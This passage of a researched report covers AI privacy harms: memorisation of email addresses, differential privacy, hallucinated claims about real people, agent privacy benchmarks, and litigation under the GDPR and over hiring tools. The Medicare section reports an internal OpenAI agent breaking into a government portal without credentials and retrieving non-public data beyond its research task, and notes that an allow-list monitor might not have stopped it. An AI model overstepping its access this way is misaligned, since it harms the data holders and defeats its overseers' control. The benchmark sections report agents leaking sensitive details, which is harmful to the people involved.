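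The two results are compatible. A blank header resembles the start of an Enron email, and the Enron emails repeat the same contact details many times. Luo and colleagues used models trained on web pages and asked for contact details in general. Their work shows that a test should not count a guess as memorisation, but not that memorisation is rare in every model. They did not study fine-tuning or attacks designed to extract personal data.

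The same doubt applies to the privacy test by Wadhwa and colleagues, who found that on at least 42% of hostile prompts, each of five models had more than a 10% chance of giving out a listed Enron email address. Each prompt listed five people with their email addresses, all from the same provider or company as the target's, and then gave the target's name. A model could often work out the address format from these examples. The test also counted any of the 3,294 listed addresses as a leak, not just the target's, so a model that copied an address from the prompt may have failed too.

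The results suggest that the models were guessing. Qwen3-4B was risky on 153 of the 300 prompts and Llama-3.3-70B on 151, although Llama is more than 17 times as large and memorisation usually increases with size. Wadhwa and colleagues' proof is still valid, because it concerns what the models output and not why. To show memorisation, they would need to run the same test on people whose addresses were not in the training data and find a lower rate.

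A person whose email address is revealed suffers the same immediate harm whether the model memorised the address or guessed it. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore count a correct address as a leak even if the model may have guessed it. An attacker gains less from a guess, because anyone who knows the person's name and their employer's address format could make the same guess without a model. Memorisation can reveal information that nobody could guess, such as a home phone number. The remedy also depends on the cause, because removing a record from the training data can prevent a model from memorising it but not from guessing its contents.

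### What differential privacy guarantees

The definition of differential privacy compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities come from random noise that the method adds during training. Epsilon (ε) sets the largest factor by which one record can raise the probability of any result. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy, and at zero the record has no effect. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to the limit set by epsilon.

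Suppose an attacker would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting an applicant's phone number from a model that had never seen it, purely by luck. If the developer adds one record containing the number, the chance can rise to at most the following, ignoring delta:

| Epsilon | Largest factor | Highest chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.0074% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.15% |
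| 8 | 2,981 | 3% |

The limit applies to the whole attack, however many attempts it includes. If 1,000 attempts would have a 0.1% chance of finding the number by luck, training the model on the record with an epsilon of 2 raises that chance to at most about 0.74%. The guarantee also doesn't require a definition of "private" that a program can check, because it applies to every record in the same way.

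The usual method changes each step of training as follows:

1. Calculate separately how each example in a batch would change the weights.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no example can have a large effect.
3. Add up the changes, and add enough random noise to hide the contribution of any one example.
4. Update the weights with the noisy total.

The second step, shrinking the changes, is not enough to prevent leaks without added noise. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, it delayed leaks in some models, but three of the four still reproduced at least half of the details that appeared 50 times in the training data.

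### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that it had trained from the start with differential privacy. According to the VaultGemma Team's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), rather than each person. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model has essentially not learned it, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it.

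The protection weakens quickly with repetition. For k copies of a record, the largest factor becomes exp(kε). Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. With seven copies and an epsilon of 2, the factor is exp(14), or about 1.2 million, which is too large to rule out a leak. The real risk may be much lower, but the proof no longer shows that. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting each user would be better where a developer knows which data belong to whom. An employer fine-tuning a model on personnel files usually knows this.

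Google also tested the model by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and comparing the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. Google detected no memorisation, but every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some. The rate had already fallen with each generation of those models, so ordinary improvements in training also help.

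VaultGemma's scores are much lower than those of Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without this protection:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna say the result is similar to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma also has an older design than Gemma 3.

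Google does not appear to have released a successor. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for this kind of training, reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion weights privately. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorised personal information during pretraining, and an employer that calls such a model "private" could mislead its staff.

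Differentially private training harms general knowledge most, because a rare fact about the world looks much like a private fact about a person. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For AI topics that the model had not seen, the original articles supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8. The figure was 32.9% before fine-tuning, so private training had taught the model little or nothing about these topics. The model wrote false claims in place of the facts it had not learned.

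Private training can work better in practice than its formal guarantee implies. With an epsilon of 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of the planted details from any of the four models, even details that appeared 50 times in the training data. The formal guarantee is meaningless for details repeated that often, so the evidence that they were protected is only empirical. It is also limited, because only 80 details were planted 50 times each, and finding no leaks among 80 cannot rule out a leak rate of nearly 4%. The loss in quality also varied from model to model.

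### Filters and unlearning

Developers more often try to remove personal information before training or block it afterwards, but neither approach limits what a model can reveal about a record the filter misses. Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data for its Gemma models. Those trained without differential privacy still memorised some text, which may or may not have been personal. Removing duplicates should help a great deal, because addresses that appeared at least 14 times in the training data accounted for 83% of those recovered in Makhlouf and colleagues' tests. But the models also produced three addresses that appeared only once.

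An output filter can block every address on a fixed list, but that list is another collection of personal data that somebody has to compile and protect. The filter would also miss an address written in an unexpected form.

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data after training. If an applicant asks a developer to delete her records, the developer can retrain the model from the beginning without them, which removes their influence completely but takes as much computation as the original training. Less intensive methods adjust the existing weights until the model no longer produces the information in tests. For large language models, these methods usually come with no proof that the information is gone, and a few failed attempts to extract it are weak evidence because an attacker can make thousands. Researchers are still working out how to check the results. Google Research's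 publication list, *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, includes a new framework, dated June 2026, for auditing unlearning.

Even full retraining cannot stop a model from guessing. If the applicant's email address follows her employer's usual format, a model that was not trained on it can still construct it from her name.

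## False statements about real people and private facts passed to the wrong person

A model can often guess a work email address correctly from a name, because companies build addresses to a pattern, but it can't work out a birthday this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

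Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these "hallucinations". A model can also do harm by passing a true fact from one person's email to someone who should not see it. Both harms can occur even if the model has not memorised a record, so removing personal data from the training text does not prevent them.

### Why a model invents birthdays

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. Removing one statement at random has a 20% chance of removing that person's birthday from the set entirely. By the same reasoning, the next birthday statement from the same kind of text has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that is absent from the training set. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

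Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its training text. About 20% of the birthday statements in text it has not seen would be new to the model, so a model that imitates well will produce birthday statements that were not in its training text about 20% of the time. It has no information about those dates, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. About 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, even if the training text contained no errors.

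Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. For at least 99% of training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F/H is the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. A model is calibrated if it produces each kind of statement about as often as real text does, and miscalibration measures how far the model departs from those frequencies. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.7 percentage points.

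The theorem works best for facts such as who ate what for lunch, where and when, because false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays, 300 × F/H is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. Subtracting that from 20% gives a negative number, so this version of the theorem proves nothing about birthdays.

A later argument by Kalai and colleagues does cover birthdays. It starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. A program calls a statement true if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

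error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For people whose birthdays the model has never seen, no cut-off can separate the right date from the wrong ones. If the program rejects all those dates, it misjudges 20% of the true statements. True statements make up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%, and doubling it gives 20%. V/E is only 1/364, or 0.3 points, and δ is usually small for a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only. The error rate is therefore at least slightly under 20%.

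Both results concern arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when they follow a rule, such as sums, or appear many times in the training data. The title of a published article usually appears in several places, so the theorem does not explain why models have invented so many references.

More training text is not a proven solution. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 bound becomes empty once the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible statements, but an empty bound does not show that a model has stopped inventing facts. The same paper also derives further lower bounds to complement the 2023 one.

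### Declining to answer

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" is useless, but it never invents a birthday. Their bound doesn't rule this out, because such a model imitates ordinary text very badly, which makes δ large.

Developers can make the same trade less drastically. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reduces hallucination by making a model less calibrated, so it concentrates its probability on facts it has learned well. A developer can also have the model consult a database. If ordinary code then blocks every birthday that does not match the database, the only wrong birthdays left are those in the database.

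Models still guess partly because of how developers grade them. Many benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave most of the reward for guessing in place.

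General error rates are a poor guide to how often a model is wrong about a particular person. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), by the privacy organisation noyb, cites a New York Times report that chatbots invent information between 3% and 27% of the time. The models behind that estimate are long out of date. The theory also predicts far more errors about people who rarely appear in the training text than about celebrities. An employer who wants to know how often a model gets applicants wrong would have to test it on people as obscure as the applicants.

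### A murder that never happened

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened. But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) explains that ChatGPT got his home town and the number and gender of his children right. An acquaintance who recognised those details would have had more reason to believe the rest.

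The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* points out that it is still unclear how the true details got into the answer. The theorems do not explain this either. They predict that a base model will make mistakes about obscure people, but not that one of those mistakes will be an accusation of murder.

In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, and to consider fining the company. OpenAI replied that it had since updated the version of ChatGPT involved. The newer version searches the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb confirms that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer.

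The complaint also argues that the false information may still be inside the model, and that only complete retraining could ensure its removal. This assumes that the model stored the story. If it generated the story while answering, there may be no false record to remove, and a model retrained on the same text could generate a false story about a different crime. Holmen has better grounds for complaining that he cannot check whether the false information is still there. According to noyb, OpenAI does not comply with users' right to see what data it holds about them.

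Web search is a real improvement, but only if it finds pages about the right person and the model reports them correctly. Someone with almost no presence online may gain little from it.

### Why blocking is not correcting

In April 2024, noyb had filed a complaint in Austria about a much smaller error. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing the person's name, but only by blocking all information about them.

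A clerk can correct a wrong date in a personnel database without changing anything else. A language model has no separate field for the date, and the weights that produce it also help produce many other statements, so changing them may alter answers about other people.

A filter that blocks one wrong date is not enough, because the model may give a different wrong date next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did. A filter that blocks every date except the right one would also have to recognise indirect statements, such as "turned 50 last spring". Blocking the person's name is more reliable, but it also blocks accurate information, possibly including information about other people with the same name.

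Neither filter changes the model, so another product that uses the same model without the filter can repeat the error. Filtering only hides the error, which may or may not satisfy a company's legal duties of accuracy and erasure.

### A stranger's phone number

An AI system that makes up an answer can also disclose a real person's personal information. In June 2025, The Guardian reported that Barry Smethurst had asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for the customer service number of TransPennine Express, a train company. The assistant gave him the mobile number of an unconnected WhatsApp user in Oxfordshire.

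The incident exposed one person's phone number to one stranger, but it does not show that the assistant had looked up anyone's WhatsApp account. Britain has fewer than a billion possible mobile numbers and more than 80 million in use, so a number made up at random would reach somebody roughly one time in ten. The number could also have come from the training data or a web page.

A filter that blocked all phone numbers would have protected the man in Oxfordshire, but it would also have blocked the train company's number, which the user had asked for.

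### When a true fact reaches the wrong person

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, explains why such filters fail. It holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to receive.

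*PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five elements that describe a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared (the transmission principle). Changing any one of them can make an acceptable disclosure unacceptable.

Suppose an applicant emails an employer that she is having chemotherapy until March and asks to be interviewed by video. An AI agent that arranges interviews can tell the panel that the interview will be online, but it should not tell them why. If she has asked for adjustments at work, the agent may need to send the reason to the occupational health team.

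A filter that blocks names and numbers would let through "our two o'clock candidate is having chemotherapy", but it would block the phone number the applicant needs if the video link fails. Adding medical terms to the filter would stop the message to the panel, but also the one to occupational health.

Access rules like those in Cedar protect only labelled data, and the emails in an ordinary inbox aren't labelled. A program would have to work out from the text that the email concerns health, whom it is about, and what the applicant agreed to. Even with perfect labels, somebody would have to decide what the norms are, and people disagree about, for example, whether a manager should know why an employee is away.

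### Tests of agents that handle email and files

Early tests measured whether models could judge such cases. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes ConfAIde, a 2024 benchmark, as one of several that used invented scenarios to test whether a model understood the elements of an information flow and could tell whether the flow was appropriate. But a model that answers correctly may still disclose the information when it carries out a task, so researchers later began to study what agents do.

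AgentDAM (2025), one of the first of these tests, had agents use realistic websites. It put sensitive data into the instructions and counted any use of the data as a leak, whoever received it. As *PrivacyFlow* notes, this measures whether agents use as little data as possible. It does not measure contextual integrity, because sending a patient's symptoms to her own doctor could count as a leak.

*CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on office tasks. Each task typically included four sensitive items and four that the agent needed to pass on. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Even at the lowest rate, an agent handling ten such tasks independently of one another would have an 82% chance of at least one violation.

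Those two models are now old, and another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the tasks and graded the results, so the figures are only a rough guide to what an office would see today. Agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.40. A low violation rate may therefore mean only that an agent leaves out much of what its readers need. An employer comparing agents should ask for the violation rate and for how much of the necessary information each agent passes on.

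Newer models can still make this kind of mistake. *AgentCIScope* (October 2026) shows an agent running on GPT-6 Astra with access to Gmail and Google Docs. The agent violated contextual integrity when it sent an update about a candidate at the request of someone in human resources. This single example doesn't show how often such violations happen.

Most of these tests also end after one task. *PrivacyFlow* reports finding no earlier benchmark that follows a single agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment. A real assistant might read about the chemotherapy in January and draft a reference for the same person in June. If it mentioned the chemotherapy in the reference, a test that starts afresh for each task would miss the disclosure.

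The employer can reduce the risk without fully defining the norms. It could give the agent that arranges interviews access only to calendars, and require a person to approve any message that draws on a candidate's emails. As long as the access limits hold, the first measure gives a firm guarantee, because an agent cannot disclose information it has never received.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past such limits on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government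 body, then broke into the Medicare portal.

OpenAI told the government that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created and read back a small test file, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient-level records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or set up a way to regain access later.

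The portal held aggregate data about health spending and drug subsidies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information accessed "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public. The breach was serious, but there is no evidence that it exposed anyone's medical history. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called its direct implications minor but warned that a similar breach elsewhere might be worse, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

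The government's assurance was cautious at first. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The government depended heavily on OpenAI's account. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them later that month.

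A monitor that restricted the agent to approved websites might not have prevented the breach, because a list of approved sites for research on medical spending would probably have included this portal. The agent sent its instructions through the portal's public interface, so the monitor would have had to distinguish an ordinary request for statistics from one that exploited an unreported flaw.

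## Who is responsible when the output cannot be guaranteed

Someone has to answer for the harm when a model invents a crime or leaks a file, even if nobody could have guaranteed that it wouldn't. The privacy organisation noyb argues that a company that cannot meet a legal duty should not offer the product. A court in Georgia instead considered whether the company had taken reasonable care, and gave weight to its warnings. Amer and colleagues hold that everyone involved remains responsible even though perfection is impossible, including the people who buy and regulate these systems.

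### A duty the product cannot meet

noyb relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, as EU law has since 1995. Other articles give people the right to see the data a company holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in many cases, to have data erased. OpenAI told the public figure with the wrong birthday that it could not correct the date. A lawyer for noyb concluded that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals".

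In its complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, noyb also rejected two partial remedies. It argued that warning users that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not make a false statement accurate, and that blocking the statement is not enough because the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT. In May 2024 the task force reported that warning users that output may be wrong helps them but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. It also said that companies cannot excuse a failure to comply by claiming that compliance is technically impossible.

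However, Article 5 is less strict than noyb's summary implies. It requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, taking into account what the data are for. A personnel department that records a wrong birthday and promptly corrects it has probably complied. noyb's best argument is therefore that OpenAI said it couldn't correct a known error, which is worse than making one. noyb's conclusion is also very broad. If chatbots could not generate data about individuals, they could not falsely accuse Holmen, but they also could not name the prime minister.

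### Reasonable care and honest warnings

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun news site AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the foundation had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI in what was apparently the first defamation case over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

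A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate. Riehl never published the claim, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he admitted he had not believed it.

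Cason also found no negligence and no "actual malice", the ABA Journal reports. Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or seriously doubting that it is true. Walters had argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents claims about people, which is close to noyb's position. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, not negligence, because OpenAI would be liable however careful it had been.

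The ruling does not establish that a warning is always enough. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, says that Cason decided the case on several independent grounds, including that Walters had suffered no actual harm. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The facts were also unusually good for OpenAI, because the only person known to have received the claim from ChatGPT doubted and checked it.

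A warning does much less for the person described. A recruiter who reads in a generated summary that a candidate was dismissed for theft may interview someone else, even after seeing the warning many times. The candidate sees neither the warning nor the summary. An employer that relies on the summary despite the warning may be careless, so the warning can shift responsibility from the developer to the employer.

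### Three questions for policymakers

Amer and colleagues call it a moral failure to use either a promise of perfection or the impossibility of perfection to avoid responsibility. They want policymakers to put three questions to anyone who proposes a system or a restriction on one:

1. What exactly is the assurance? The answer should specify the rules and circumstances it covers, and separate what somebody has proved from what somebody has measured or merely expects.
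2. What might the restriction cost? A guard that blocks harmless outputs can do damage too, for example by withholding a warning that someone needed.
3. Who can question the system and repair it? The answer should identify people with the information, time and authority to challenge results, change the rules or suspend use.

The second question counts against some easy fixes, such as a filter that stops an agent from ever mentioning health, even to the occupational health team. Amer and colleagues object to treating a blocked output as harmless without checking, though they do not claim that blocking usually does more harm than good.

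The third question is a test of human review. A recruiter with 20 seconds to approve each summary and no access to the original CV is formally in charge but cannot catch a mistake. Amer and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements like this, in which the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for a system they could barely control.

These questions would make a vendor's promises much easier to judge, but a court would still have to decide who should pay when a promise fails. The questions are compatible with either noyb's strict rule or Georgia's lenient one.

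### Whether a model itself contains personal data

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the GDPR applies to a chatbot's answer about a real person. They disagree about whether it also applies to the weights that produced the answer.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and adjusts weights that represent relationships between them, so the authority reasoned that the model keeps no record of any individual that someone could look up. It knew that attackers had extracted training text, but thought that this could take disproportionate effort. On this view, people can demand correction or erasure of a system's inputs and outputs, but not changes to the model. It also follows that a company may lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully, because storing the model does not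 involve processing personal data.

The European Data Protection Board took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain such data through ordinary prompts, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

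Three practical consequences depend on the answer:

- **Erasure.** If a model contains someone's data, a filter on its outputs may not satisfy a request for erasure. The Board said that authorities could even order a company to delete a model, if that is proportionate.
- **Unlawful training.** If the model contains personal data, a company that deploys it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not taint its later use.
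- **Copying.** Anyone who downloads the weights of a model that contains personal data may take on duties under the GDPR by storing them.

The evidence on memorisation fits the Board's approach better. Hamburg is right that the weights contain no table of names and addresses, but the older open model GPT-J-6B produced hundreds of real Enron email addresses from blank headers with little effort. But the Board does not say how small a chance is "insignificant". A developer could call the risk insignificant for addresses that appeared only once in the training data, but hardly for those that appeared at least 50 times, and the same model can contain both.

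The dispute over whether a model's weights contain personal data matters less for invented facts. The answer about Holmen was inaccurate personal data whether or not the story was in the weights.

### Italy's annulled fine and the plans to amend the GDPR

Courts have so far done little to settle these questions. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) records no other fine.

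The court ruled only on jurisdiction, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so Italy should have handed the case over. The allegations, which include training models without a legal basis and failing to report a data breach, remain open and will presumably go to Ireland. None of them concerns false statements about people, so even a ruling on the merits would have left noyb's main argument untested.

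The EU may change the law first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. That might have helped a company that only stores a model's weights argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. National governments rejected the change when they agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

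The governments supported making it easier to train AI on personal data. In *AI* (2026), noyb objects that the governments' text would presume companies have a legitimate interest in using almost any personal data "in the context of AI", without asking for consent. The text refers to people's right to object and to companies' duty to take protective measures, but noyb points out that both already apply. These changes concern permission to use data, not the accuracy of a model's output about people.

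None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree its own position before final negotiations can start. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice dated 7 December 2026 from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its talks because of divisions in its largest group.

### Mobley v. Workday

In discrimination cases, several companies may have contributed to the decision. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Employers that used Workday's software had rejected him, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as their agent if they had delegated part of the screening to the software.

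The EU's highest court had reached a similar result in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In both cases, a supplier could be responsible even though another company had the final say.

The tools in the Workday case do not appear to be generative. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the court filings, describes three features that match or rank people: Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advert, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The case is therefore not evidence about how language models treat applicants, but the court's answer on agency could also affect a vendor whose model writes summaries.

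On 22 June 2026 Lin let the plaintiffs continue with claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters (MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims*, 2026). She also revived a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, but dismissed other parts of the complaint. According to HR Dive, the woman's revised claim linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

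These rulings decide what the plaintiffs may try to prove. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim as a collective action, a group lawsuit that each member has to opt into. The plaintiffs also want to represent much larger classes of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the classes and break up the collective. Bot Mutiny reports its main arguments:

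- Workday is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", since recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject.
- There is no evidence that the tools ever scored most of the 15,000.
- Applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

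The third argument is weak as evidence about bias. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply, so different groups could get the same outcomes at very different rates. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Disparate impact is visible only in statistics about groups, and nobody can calculate the rate for older applicants without knowing which applicants are older. But the missing ages do not show that the tools are fair.

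Workday has run its own tests for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney–client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Privilege may encourage companies to test candidly, but it also keeps the most useful evidence from the people who may have been harmed. US courts generally don't let a company rely on privileged results in its defence while keeping the rest secret, so Workday may have to choose between using its results and withholding the data.

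Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue one by one, and few people would pay for a statistical expert over a single rejected application.

### Employers that blame the software

Workday says that employers made the decisions, but an employer might answer that the software did. Under a Connecticut law that applies from 1 October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by pointing to its use of an automated tool, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing does not automatically protect the employer. Mills's articles give two different bill numbers for Connecticut's new rules, so employers should check the statute itself.

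Mills describes the law as covering tools whose output, such as a rank, score, classification or recommendation, meaningfully alters an employment decision. A CV summary is not obviously any of these. Its closing sentence might count as a recommendation if it judges how well the candidate suits the job, and that sentence changed most in the tests by Nghiem and colleagues.

Federal policy has moved the other way. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the federal employment regulator's disparate-impact guidelines conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). In September the attorneys general of 14 states replied that the doctrine remains lawful and enforceable.

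The office's opinions normally guide federal agencies but do not bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on it. The memo's main effect is probably that applicants will get less help from the federal government.

### What the EU AI Act asks of hiring tools

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, treats software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. It classifies a system by its intended purpose, so a generative model that summarises CVs can fall under the same rules as a ranking program. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people. A tool that assesses a candidate's suitability in its summary is probably profiling them.

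The Act requires the provider of such a system to:

- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, and how it was measured, in the instructions;
- test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance;
- examine the data used for training and testing for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them;
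- design the system so that people can oversee it and are aware of the tendency to trust its output too much.

The duty to examine data is hard to meet for a company that builds a CV tool on another developer's language model, because the company may never have seen the pretraining text. The Act also treats a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as the provider, with the provider's duties. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to screen CVs could therefore have to test and document the system itself.

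The duties were to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

### Results, processes and error rates

Amer and colleagues recommend that rules state a tolerated error rate. The table compares that recommendation with the rules above and with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools.

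| Rule | What it demands | How much error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR duty of accuracy | A result, softened by "every reasonable step" | No figure |
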